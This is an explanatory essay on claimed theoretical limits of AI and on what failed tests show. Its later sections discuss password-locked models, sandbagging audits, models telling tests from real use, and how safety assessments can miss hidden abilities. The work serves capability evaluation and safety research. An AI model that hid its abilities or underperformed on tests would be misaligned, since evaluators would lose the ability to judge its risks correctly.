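A failure rate for old conjectures is no guide to a theorem. Several well-known arguments that AI can't do something start from theorems, and nearly all of the theorems are correct. When the arguments fail, it is usually in the step from the theorem to the machines that people build. Five questions help to check that step:

- Does the limit concern the worst case, or the cases that usually come up?
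- Does it rule out only exact answers, or good approximations as well?
- Does it apply to one design or to every possible system?
- At what size of input does it start to matter?
- Do people face the same limit?

### Perceptrons

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort pictures into two classes. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert studied an abstract version. Each of many detectors tests the picture and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. The machine multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Learning changes the weights but not the detectors.

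If there were no limits on the detectors, a single one could do the whole job and the vote would add nothing. Minsky and Papert therefore restricted each detector's input to either a small region or a small number of points. Detectors that each take three points as input can still check for a dent or a hole, because a figure has one when some white point lies between two black ones. But no perceptron whose detectors are restricted to small regions can determine whether a figure is in one piece.

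A figure made of three long horizontal bars, one above the other, with a short link at each end, shows why. Each link joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If one link goes up and the other goes down, the figure is in one piece. If both go up, the bottom bar is disconnected, and if both go down, the top bar is.

Suppose that no detector covers both ends. With both links up, the total has to stay at or below the threshold, say 3 below it. Turning only the left link down puts the figure in one piece, so it must raise the total by more than 3, and the same goes for the right link. Since no detector covers both ends, the two effects add up, and turning both links down raises the total by more than 6. The total is then above the threshold, so the machine wrongly classifies the figure as in one piece.

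The book also proves that at least one detector must look at all the points to determine whether the number of black points is odd. Adding more layers removes this requirement. A tiny network can tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on. One unit checks whether at least one input is on, another checks whether both are, and a third subtracts the second result from the first. We can apply this network to pairs of points, then to pairs of results, and so on. Twenty rounds are enough for a million points, and no unit has more than two inputs.

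Minsky and Papert had no comparable theorem about networks with several layers. They offered only an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", which O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. The lapse is odd because their introduction warns against relying on unproved beliefs. They complain that every computer scientist "knows" roughly how many multiplications it takes to solve n linear equations, though nobody could begin to prove it. The standard method takes on the order of n³, and Strassen's paper of the same year showed how to do better.

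Papert (1988) wrote that people had read the book as proof that neural networks were dead as models of the mind, but that it had demonstrated "something much less than this" about networks with one layer. By then researchers were training networks with several layers, using methods that led directly to today's systems.

In a later recording, Minsky still called it a false rumour that such networks had escaped the problem. He had a point about networks of fixed depth. If every unit has two inputs, the output of a ten-layer network depends on at most 1,024 points, so the network can't determine whether the number of black points in a larger picture is odd. But this only sets a minimum depth for the network.

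People have trouble with the same task. Most can't tell whether one of the tangled figures on the book's cover is in one piece until they trace the line with a finger. Tracing takes many small steps one after another, which a single round of voting can't do.

### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much broader claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have proved that creating a system with human-like cognition by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow astronomically as situations become more complex. If so, any AI system built in the next few decades would be at best a "decoy".

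The argument starts from assumptions that favour an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. She has perfect data and can draw as many examples as she likes of a situation and what a person did in it. The argument also assumes that human behaviour comes from some algorithm, which may be fast to run, so a solution exists.

Her target is also very low. She only needs a program of limited length that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. If only one of two possible behaviours is human-like, chance is 50 percent. For situations described by 100 binary digits, a program that picks the human-like behaviour 50.01 percent of the time could count as a success. Her method also only has to produce such a program some of the time.

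The proof links this task to an artificial one called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies pairs of inputs and yes-or-no outputs, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every output, or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT. The reduction then works like this:

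1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has an efficient learning method.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its pairs to the method, as though they were situations and human behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh pairs, repeat the whole process many times, and keep the best program.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats chance, and "chance" if it doesn't.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. If that is impossible, Dr Ingenia has no such method.

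Van Rooij and colleagues accept that the problem may be solvable for very simple situations, but they extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language or perception. They reason that if engineers could efficiently model each ability and efficiently combine the models, they would have an efficient method for the whole, which the theorem rules out.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the second step fails. Dr Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, and a method that learns human behaviour may be useless on them. The reduction works only if the method can learn from every such source, and the appendix to the original paper requires a method that learns "regardless of the distribution". But then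 the theorem is about learning arbitrary rules from examples, and researchers have known since the 1980s that no efficient method can be expected to do that.

Guerzhoy shows that something must be wrong by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. The proof stays the same, because it never uses any fact about people. It would therefore show that no one can train a computer to classify these photographs, but researchers did so in 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that a machine can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

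Before the paper came out in a journal, van Rooij had stressed online that the proof allows only data sources that a computer can sample efficiently, not every conceivable source. Guerzhoy replies that this excludes far too little. An efficient program can produce gibberish that no person would utter, or outputs of a cryptographic scrambling function designed so that nobody can learn to predict them. Human behaviour is highly structured. For instance, a record of chess games contains only legal moves, apart from a few mistakes.

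One way to repair the proof might be to argue that people can carry out algorithms, including scrambling functions, so some human behaviour is unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads. They can do more with pen and paper, but then the intermediate steps are also behaviour, and seeing them may make the rule easy to learn. If the record leaves those steps out, the task may be impossible, but that would hardly show a failure to learn human-like intelligence. For example, no one can predict the messages a person encrypts with a secret random key.

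A repaired proof would also need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. The network that succeeded on ImageNet had a design suited to pictures. Children learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples, presumably because evolution has given their brains a suitable bias. If the theorem covered every way of learning human behaviour, it would be hard to explain how children learn it.

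The theorem is stronger than most in this area, since it covers rough approximations and every learning method. Its weakness is that it concerns the worst source of data, while the conclusion drawn from it is about one particular source. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that human-like AI can't be achieved by learning, and his objection seems decisive on that point.

### Answering in one pass

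A transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots, reads a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a fixed number of layers to choose the next token. A longer text gives each layer more to do but doesn't add layers, so the network can perform only a limited number of steps one after another before it chooses a token.

Suppose that five cups stand in a row and a text lists a thousand rearrangements of them, each of which may move all five. Someone can easily work out where each cup ends up by following the list line by line. A transformer that has to give the answer as its next token must combine all thousand lines within its fixed number of layers.

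In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a limit on what a transformer can do in this situation. They assumed that the number of bits it uses for each internal value grows only like the logarithm of the text's length. Everything such a transformer can compute can also be computed by circuits of a class called TC⁰, which have a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of gates. Each gate takes a vote among its inputs, much like the last stage of a perceptron. By a theorem David Barrington proved in the 1980s, if TC⁰ circuits could track five cups through lists of any length, they could also evaluate any logical formula. Most specialists think TC⁰ circuits can't evaluate every formula, but Merrill and Sabharwal had to assume that. Circuits of fixed depth can track four cups or fewer.

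The limit disappears if the model may write down the order of the cups after each line. Five cups have 120 possible orders, and there are 120 possible rearrangements, so each step is a lookup of one of 14,400 results. The model then reads the order it wrote and applies the next rearrangement. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time if the number of written steps may grow like any fixed power of the input length. They also showed that it gains little if it may write only a logarithmic number of steps.

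The bounds on combining sub-answers that Quanta Magazine reported, such as those for the zebra riddle, also apply to models that answer without working through the steps. Writing out the steps adds work, since a cup problem with a thousand lines takes about a thousand steps. Even if a theorem establishes what some setting of the weights could do, training may not find that setting. How reasoning models perform on long problems in practice has to be tested.

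Even for a single pass, the limit may lie far beyond realistic sizes. The theorem rules out one network that works for lists of every length, which nobody needs. A network can combine the rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, as with the black points earlier. Bingbin Liu and colleagues described transformers of this kind, whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of lines. A million lines take 20 rounds. If each round needed four layers (an invented figure), the network would need 80 layers. GPT-3 had 96 in 2020.

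People track cups by watching one move at a time, and they would do much worse than any of these networks if asked to name the final order at a glance.

### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, called hallucinations. In 2024 Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli published a proof that no language model can avoid them entirely. Their method resembles the one Blum used to build a problem with no fastest program.

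Suppose all the models are numbered, and so are all possible questions. Let the correct answer to question 1 be something that model 1 doesn't say, the correct answer to question 2 be something that neither model 1 nor model 2 says, and so on. Model 50 is then wrong on question 50 and every later question, and the same is true of each model from its own number onwards. As long as every model always gives some answer, a computer can work out the correct ones, so the "truth" here is a definite function.

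But someone designed that truth after seeing the models. If we choose the subject first, the conclusion no longer follows. For example, multiplication has a definite answer for every pair of whole numbers, and a simple program gets all of them right. Guerzhoy similarly objects that although every learner fails on some source of data, that source needn't be the one we care about.

The proof also counts every mistake as a hallucination, including "I don't know" when that isn't the defined answer. If a person's answers came from a computable process, we could add that person to the list.

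The argument doesn't limit how often a model is wrong. A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still have a tiny error rate, just as infinitely many whole numbers are powers of ten but only seven of the first million are. In 2025 Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues proved that, when questions come from a fixed source, enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes, even though the impossibility theorem still holds.

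Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala gave a more informative result in 2024, which does concern rates. It applies to facts without a pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements about birthdays, 200 of them about people whose birthday appears only once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good then gives a roughly 20 percent chance that the next such statement from the same source will be about somebody new.

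A calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things occur in the text, will therefore also produce statements about new people roughly 20 percent of the time. Their birthdays can't be inferred from the text, so nearly all of these statements will be false. The model could avoid this by repeating only statements from the text, but then it would not be calibrated. The result doesn't apply to facts that appear many times or follow from a rule, such as the sum of two numbers.

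It also concerns a model that has been trained on text but not yet taught when to decline to answer. Kalai, Vempala and two co-authors wrote in 2025 that hallucinations are avoidable in principle. A system that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never makes anything up, though it may not be much use.

They blame the persistence of hallucination partly on tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of gaining a point and loses nothing if it is wrong. If a wrong answer lost nine points, guessing would raise the model's expected score only if it was more than 90 percent sure. The model would still have to choose between answering fewer questions and making more mistakes, as would a person asked about a stranger's birthday.

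### The cost of attention

A transformer's attention step compares each token in a text with every other token. Each comparison gives a score that determines a weight, and the result for each token is a weighted average of values attached to the others. A text of n tokens has about n² pairs, so a million tokens give about a trillion. The results take up much less space, so their size alone doesn't explain why the work should grow like n², and a better method might be able to skip most of the comparisons.

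Suppose a shop has a million customers in each of two towns and wants to find a pair, one from each town, with no purchase in common. Computer scientists call this the orthogonal vectors problem, because you can write each customer's purchases as a row of zeros and ones. With n customers in each town, comparing every pair takes about n² steps, not counting the time each comparison takes. There is probably no much faster method, if another problem is as hard as it looks.

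A fast method for computing attention would solve this problem. We represent each customer as a token and have the tokens from one town attend to those from the other. Attention turns a score s into a weight of e^s, and we set each pair's score to −15 times the number of purchases they share. A pair with nothing in common then has a weight of 1, and any other pair has a weight of at most e^(−15), or about 0.0000003. A million of these smaller weights add up to at most 0.31, which is still less than the weight of one pair with nothing in common.

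To get the answer, we attach the value 1 to every customer of the second town and add a dummy with weight 1 and value 0. The weighted average is then at least 0.5 for a customer with a match and at most 0.31/1.31, or about 0.24, for a customer without one. This gap is wide enough that even a rough approximation of attention can tell the two cases apart.

The link to SETH, the assumption that puzzles with long rules take almost 2^n steps, comes from a 2005 reduction by Ryan Williams. It splits the n switches into two halves, one for each town, and treats each setting of a half as a customer whose purchases are the rules it leaves unsatisfied. If two customers from different towns have no purchases in common, their settings together satisfy every rule. Each town has 2^(n/2) customers, so comparing all pairs takes 2^n steps, and any method with an exponent below 2 would refute SETH.

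In 2022 Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues showed that, if SETH holds, even approximating attention takes roughly quadratic time in the input length n. In 2023 Josh Alman and Zhao Song found that, for vectors whose length is proportional to log n, the time needed depends on the size of the entries. If the entries stay well below √(log n), a method with an exponent close to 1 gives good approximations. Once they reach about that size, no method with an exponent below 2 can do so if SETH holds.

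If the October refutations of ETH are correct, SETH can no longer support these limits, but many of them can be restated using the assumption that the orthogonal vectors problem takes about n² steps. SETH implies that assumption, but nobody has shown the reverse, so the assumption could be true even if SETH is false.

How much support the separate assumption still has depends on how many different products the shop sells. If that number can be very large, the separate assumption follows from the one about puzzles with no limit on the length of their rules, which the new algorithms don't settle.

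This derivation fails if the number of products is only proportional to log n, because it would then need a way to reduce the number of rules, and Brunner and colleagues note that no suitable method is known for rules of unlimited length. Alman and Song's limit concerns short vectors, so keeping it without SETH means assuming directly that the short version of orthogonal vectors is hard. The evidence for this assumption is mostly that researchers have looked for a method that would refute it and haven't found one. The best known method, from 2015, does beat n² for short vectors, but its advantage shrinks towards nothing as the vectors get longer relative to log n.

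Either way, this limits a transformer's speed, not what it can do. Quadratic time is expensive for a long text, but companies pay for it. The limit also isn't specific to transformers. Alman and Hantao Yu proved in 2024 that, under the same kind of assumption, no system, including a team of people, can find the most similar pair in a large collection of documents in much less than quadratic time. This rules out any design that avoids quadratic work, while a transformer can do the task.

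### A theorem about a narrow class, read as a ceiling

| Argument | Cases | Approximate answers | Systems covered | Size at which it matters | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons | Worst | Not covered | One layer of local detectors | Pictures wider than a detector's view | Same trouble at a glance |
| Learning human behaviour | Worst source of data | Covered | Any efficient learner | Not stated | Would apply to learning from scratch |
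| One-pass transformers | Worst | Not covered | Fixed depth, no written steps | Possibly beyond any real text | Same trouble at a glance |
| Hallucination, by listing models | Worst "truth" | Any error counts | Any computable system | Not stated | Would apply if computable |
| Hallucination, birthdays | Typical | Gives a rate | Calibrated models that don't decline | Ordinary training data | Same choice |
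| Attention | Worst | Covered within limits | Any method for this step | Concerns growth only | Same limit on the task |

Each of these theorems depends heavily on a condition that the popular version leaves out. "No perceptron with local detectors" became "no neural network", and "no method that learns from every source" became "no method that learns from people". This mistake is easy to make because the short version sounds like a summary of the long one.

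The results that cover every system are limited in other ways, because they either let an opponent choose the data or the truth after seeing the machine, or restrict only how fast the work can be done. The birthday result is the only one in the table about typical cases. It is also the most modest, since a model can avoid the limit by answering "I don't know".

Engineers can use the same theorems to find out what to change. The limit on perceptrons and the limit on a single pass each depend on a condition stated explicitly in the proof. Adding layers removed the first condition, and letting the model write out intermediate steps removes the second.

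## What failed attempts and plateaus show about AI models

Theorems set few firm limits on AI systems, so most claims that a model can't do something rest on tests it failed. A failed test is a kind of failed search, in which the tester looks for a prompt, a tool or extra training that would get the model to do the task. Here d is the chance that the tester finds one if the model has the ability.

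*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do so with some reasonable prompt, and a prompt that supplies the ability does not count as reasonable. For example, a prompt testing whether a model can translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not include a French dictionary.

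Running one prompt many times can reveal an ability only if the model sometimes succeeds with that prompt. If it succeeds half the time, eight runs will almost certainly reveal the ability. If it succeeds once in a thousand runs, a hundred runs have less than a 10 percent chance of revealing it, yet a million users running the prompt once each would see about a thousand successes.

### Abilities that researchers hid

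Testers usually can't measure d, because they don't know which abilities they have missed. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. The models' score with the password showed how much ability there was to recover.

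The tasks included writing programs, explaining errors in programs, solving mathematics problems and answering multiple-choice questions. When answers were long, fine-tuning (further training) on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. One example can hardly teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on examples from one subject often recovered performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

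Recovery was less complete when the examples came from a mediocre model. The locked models did better than that model but often stayed far below their hidden level, however many examples they got. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens an assessment that tested Anthropic's Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude.

Researchers also tried reinforcement learning on the locked model, which needs no examples because it rewards the model's own correct answers. One version recovered most of the model's ability to write and criticise programs. It didn't do the same for mathematics, even after 32,000 graded answers, because the model produced too few correct answers to reward. A tester who had only this method might have concluded that the model was bad at mathematics. This is a problem for testing abilities beyond those of people, since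 nobody could write good examples of them.

Abilities that nobody hid on purpose may be harder to recover. In a toy task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to recover the ability as models locked later. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals that emerged in training. That study used only ten test models and one team of testers, so it provides no statistical guarantees. Even if a team found the hidden ability in all ten models, it might still miss about a quarter of cases in the long run.

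*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adds that recovering an ability is weak evidence for a method if almost any method would have recovered it. Researchers must also check that the ability is still there, because training a model to hide an ability can destroy it.

### Improvements after training

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways of improving a model after its original training and sorts them into five types: tools such as a web browser, better prompts, scaffolding (software that organises a model's work into steps), choosing the best of several answers, and generating better data for fine-tuning. It measures each gain as the multiple of the original training computation that would have raised the score by the same amount. If a tool raises a model's score from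 50 to 60, and training with five times the computation would also have produced a score of 60, the tool's gain is 5.

Most of the improvements had gains above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. The survey relied on published results rather than new experiments. An improvement that helps with one task may also do nothing for another. Some of the gains come partly from teaching the model something new, so not every gain shows that the model already had the ability. Whether the ability was already there matters little to someone worried about misuse, because users can add the same improvements.

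Academic tests often miss these gains. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and measured how far the tested models were behind the best public model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4.5. *Frontier Lag* estimates the test dates for most papers. In the 746 papers that give a date and test a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, so the 10.45-point figure may partly reflect errors in the estimated dates.

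Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering, but only about a fifth of the full papers on them mention whether the reasoning was switched on. Yet about half of all the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat the tests with newer models, so they don't know how many conclusions would change.

### One model, two harnesses

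ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple video games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. A harness is the software that shows the model the game, passes back its moves and determines what it can remember. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for OpenAI's new model with two harnesses. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

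| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the Adapter at every level of effort, even with reasoning switched off, than it ever did with the Standard harness. The best Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. A tester who had seen only the Standard results could have spent more on reasoning and still missed most of the improvement.

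The scores depend both on how many games the player solves and on how many moves it needs compared with people. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public set of games, although people can solve every game. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even when they solved a game. But with the Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

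OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported the cause in July, based on tests with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

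Harness effects can also exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison itself. With the Standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a large gain. Strands Agents, which makes its own harness, claims 99.95 percent for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16 percent, but no one outside the company has confirmed this.

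ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and it believes this harness should be enough for a future AI with general human-level ability. But the higher score is better evidence of whether Astra can learn these games. The Adapter gives the model access to its own earlier thinking and, unlike the French dictionary, doesn't supply the solution. ARC Prize also tried a harness that let Astra write and run programs, and it treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

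### Repeating the unit-distance disproof

*Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro* (Huang, 2026) describes the PNAS experiment in which GPT-5.5 Pro repeated OpenAI's disproof. The model came out nearly a month before OpenAI announced the disproof, so its training data couldn't include it, and Huang switched off web search.

In each of eight trials, Huang stated the theorem and asked the model for three promising approaches, then used a second prompt to have it turn the best one into a proof and a third to have it find and fix errors. The model used an average of about 107,000 reasoning tokens per trial. Huang judged all eight proofs correct or essentially correct, which is good evidence that the true success rate with these prompts is above roughly 70 percent. OpenAI's internal model succeeded in at most 48 percent of single attempts, but we can't compare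 the two rates without knowing that both models got equal hints and computing time.

Huang gave the model substantial hints, stating in the prompts that the theorem was true, that someone had recently proved it and that mathematicians had accepted the proof. Huang argues that asking for a proof in one run and a disproof in another would remove the hint about which side is right, at about twice the cost. But a model told that a proof exists may also search for longer. Scientific American reports that language models often try to avoid looking for new proofs by pointing to people's failed attempts, which is Kolmogorov's argument. The people who got GPT-5.6 Sol to prove another old conjecture, on cycle double covers, told it not to dismiss the problem as unsolved and to spend at least eight hours before giving up.

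The mathematician Xiao Ma also used GPT-5.5 Pro in an earlier run. The Intrinsic Perspective considers his hints minimal and easy to automate, but Huang notes that Ma assessed the model's ideas and chose which to pursue. Huang's own trials needed no such choices, which supports the view that the help could be automated. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that many cooperating copies of another company's model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the central idea of the disproof after 15 rounds of work without internet access. The result is a 22-page draft, which is weaker evidence than a checked proof.

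Huang repeated the experiment with a conjecture about sums and products that people had disproved soon afterwards. The conjecture says that for any large set of numbers, either adding all pairs or multiplying all pairs must give close to the maximum number of different results. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) reports correct disproofs in seven of eight trials. In the other trial, the model began with a poor plan, used more reasoning than in any other trial, and reported that its proof still had a gap. Anyone judging GPT-5.5 Pro by that trial alone would have underestimated it. In an earlier transcript by another user, the prompt had included the unit-distance proof and told the model to apply the same approach, which comes much closer to giving it the method.

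The Intrinsic Perspective argues that announcing a new capability should require control tests showing that older models couldn't do the task. Nobody knows which version of GPT was the first that could have disproved the unit-distance conjecture with enough help. OpenAI's new model may well have been better at such problems, but its success didn't show that the older one lacked the ability.

### The Illusion of Thinking

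In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many people took as evidence that reasoning models had reached a limit. The researchers gave puzzles of increasing size to pairs of models, one with long written reasoning and one without. The models without reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on large ones. The paper describes these results as the same "fundamental limitations" appearing at larger puzzle sizes in the reasoning models than in the others.

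One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, or 127 for seven disks and 1,023 for ten. The rule for choosing the next move is simple at any height. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time will complete seven disks without a mistake in 88 percent of attempts, ten disks in 36 percent and twelve disks in under 2 percent. Accuracy can therefore collapse even if the model reasons equally well about every move.

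*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that some answers were too long for the models' output limits. It also points out that some puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, six or more pairs can't cross under the usual rules in a boat that holds three. A score of zero on those puzzles doesn't measure the models' ability. The objection about output limits is weaker for shorter towers, where the full list of moves fits easily.

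Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, solve a tower of 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. Each call to the model handled one move, and the system used voting to catch errors. The experiment shows that a model can carry out a very long solution, but it didn't test whether a model can discover one, because the prompts included the rule for choosing moves. Apple's results still describe how the models Apple tested performed when they had to write out everything in one attempt, but they are poor evidence of a limit on language models in general.

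### Has AI writing reached a plateau?

The Intrinsic Perspective suggests that prose may be a real plateau. Language models have written passable prose for about five years, but their writing is still recognisable as AI-written and often mediocre. This is better evidence of a plateau than the puzzles are, because several companies have released many generations of models in that time and had good commercial reasons to improve them. If better prompts could fix the writing, some of the millions of users would probably have found them.

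But the companies use similar techniques, including training chatbots to give answers that raters like, which may push all the chatbots towards one style. Good prose also has no quick automatic check like the one Lean provides for proofs. And readers notice AI writing mainly when it is bad, so good AI passages often go unrecognised and aren't counted as evidence against the plateau.

Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon tested the claim more directly in 2025. They asked readers to compare short passages in the style of well-known authors without telling them which ones an AI had written. Readers with training in creative writing strongly preferred the human passages when the chatbot had only a prompt, but they preferred the chatbot's passages when the researchers had fine-tuned it on an author's complete works. At least part of the apparent plateau therefore came from how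 companies train and prompt their chatbots. The passages had at most 450 words and imitated existing authors, so a plateau in longer or more original work remains possible.

AI models also faced a possible plateau in mathematics. In May 2026, one contributor to a paper by Alon and colleagues wrote that he could more easily imagine a model that lacked some essential mathematical abilities finding a counterexample than finding a proof. If OpenAI's November lower bound for matrix multiplication is correct, an AI system has since found a major proof that isn't a counterexample.

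### When a safety assessment can claim inability

Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe to release because it can't do some dangerous task. The more serious mistake here is to miss an ability the model has, so testers should try at least as hard to find it as the people who will have access to the model. Users of an online chatbot can write prompts and build harnesses, and anyone who can download the model can usually fine-tune it as well. A large group of users can also make far more attempts than a testing team.

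A hundred similar prompts, like the fifty searchers with one technique, may all fail for the same reason, such as a bad harness setting, so testers need several different methods. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompts miss, but Greenblatt and colleagues note that it doesn't measure what a model could do with tools, so testers need to test tool use separately. They can also hide a known ability in a copy of the model and see whether their methods recover it. This gives an estimate of d, but only for abilities similar to the hidden one.

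The claim also needs a margin, because a model that narrowly fails today could succeed after a small improvement. Evaluators can get a margin by testing easier tasks that lead up to the dangerous one. A model that fails even these, despite good tools and fine-tuning, is much less likely to manage the full task than one that fails only at the last step. The survey by Davidson and colleagues suggests that the margin should cover improvements worth at least a fivefold increase in training computation.

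For the same reason, an assessment should have an expiry date, with an earlier retest if a better harness or fine-tuning method appears. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that a conclusion can become wrong even if the model doesn't change.

A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes growing experimental evidence that models can tell tests from ordinary use. The possibility of sandbagging is a problem for the argument even if no particular model is assumed to be doing it. If a model is sandbagging, many different prompts can fail for the same reason, so adding more of them hardly raises d. Fine-tuning on good examples may still work because it changes the model's behaviour directly, but the password experiments are only limited evidence for this, since their locks were simple.

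*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for better ways to infer rare or suppressed abilities that testers can't easily bring out in a laboratory. It also says that established evaluation methods can't give high-confidence assurances about a model's worst-case risks.

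## Estimates of how far AI could go beyond today's methods

Tests of existing models can't show how good a future system could be if it were built in a way nobody has tried. Researchers can still set lower and upper bounds, just as mathematicians have shown that the minimum number of multiplications needed to multiply two 3-by-3 matrices is between 19 and 23. A working example shows that some level of performance is possible, and a physical law or a proof can rule out everything above a higher level. Between those levels, the only evidence is the record of what people have tried, which is weaker.

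### The brain as an existence proof

The human brain, which runs on about 10 to 20 watts according to *Information Thermodynamics*, shows that a physical system of that size can do everything people do. It doesn't show whether a transformer can do the same, or whether any system can do better.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how powerful a computer would have to be to do the same tasks as the brain. It counts floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers. Its main method starts from synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Roughly 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses in the brain each second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

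Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and he gives less than a 10 percent chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. A chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 could do 10^14 operations a second. But he warns that the right software may be very hard to create and that a computer would also need enough memory and fast enough connections. He consulted more than 30 experts and found no consensus. His figures are estimates of what would be enough, and the most efficient method may need far less computation because it needn't work like a brain.

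People also learn from surprisingly little text. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a 13-year-old has met fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as many. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected that children also learn by seeing. He estimated that a child's eyes send the brain about 10^15 bytes in the first four years, which is more data than Llama 3's training text. But children born blind also learn to speak, so learning language evidently doesn't require that much data. Evolution may also supply part of children's ability to learn, which these estimates don't count.

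### The least energy a computation can use

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found that erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Erasing one bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The laws of physics never merge two different states of the world into one, so the difference between the bit's two possible earlier values has to survive somewhere, and it ends up in the surroundings as heat. The minimum heat per bit is k × T × ln 2, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule is enough for roughly 3 × 10^20 erasures.

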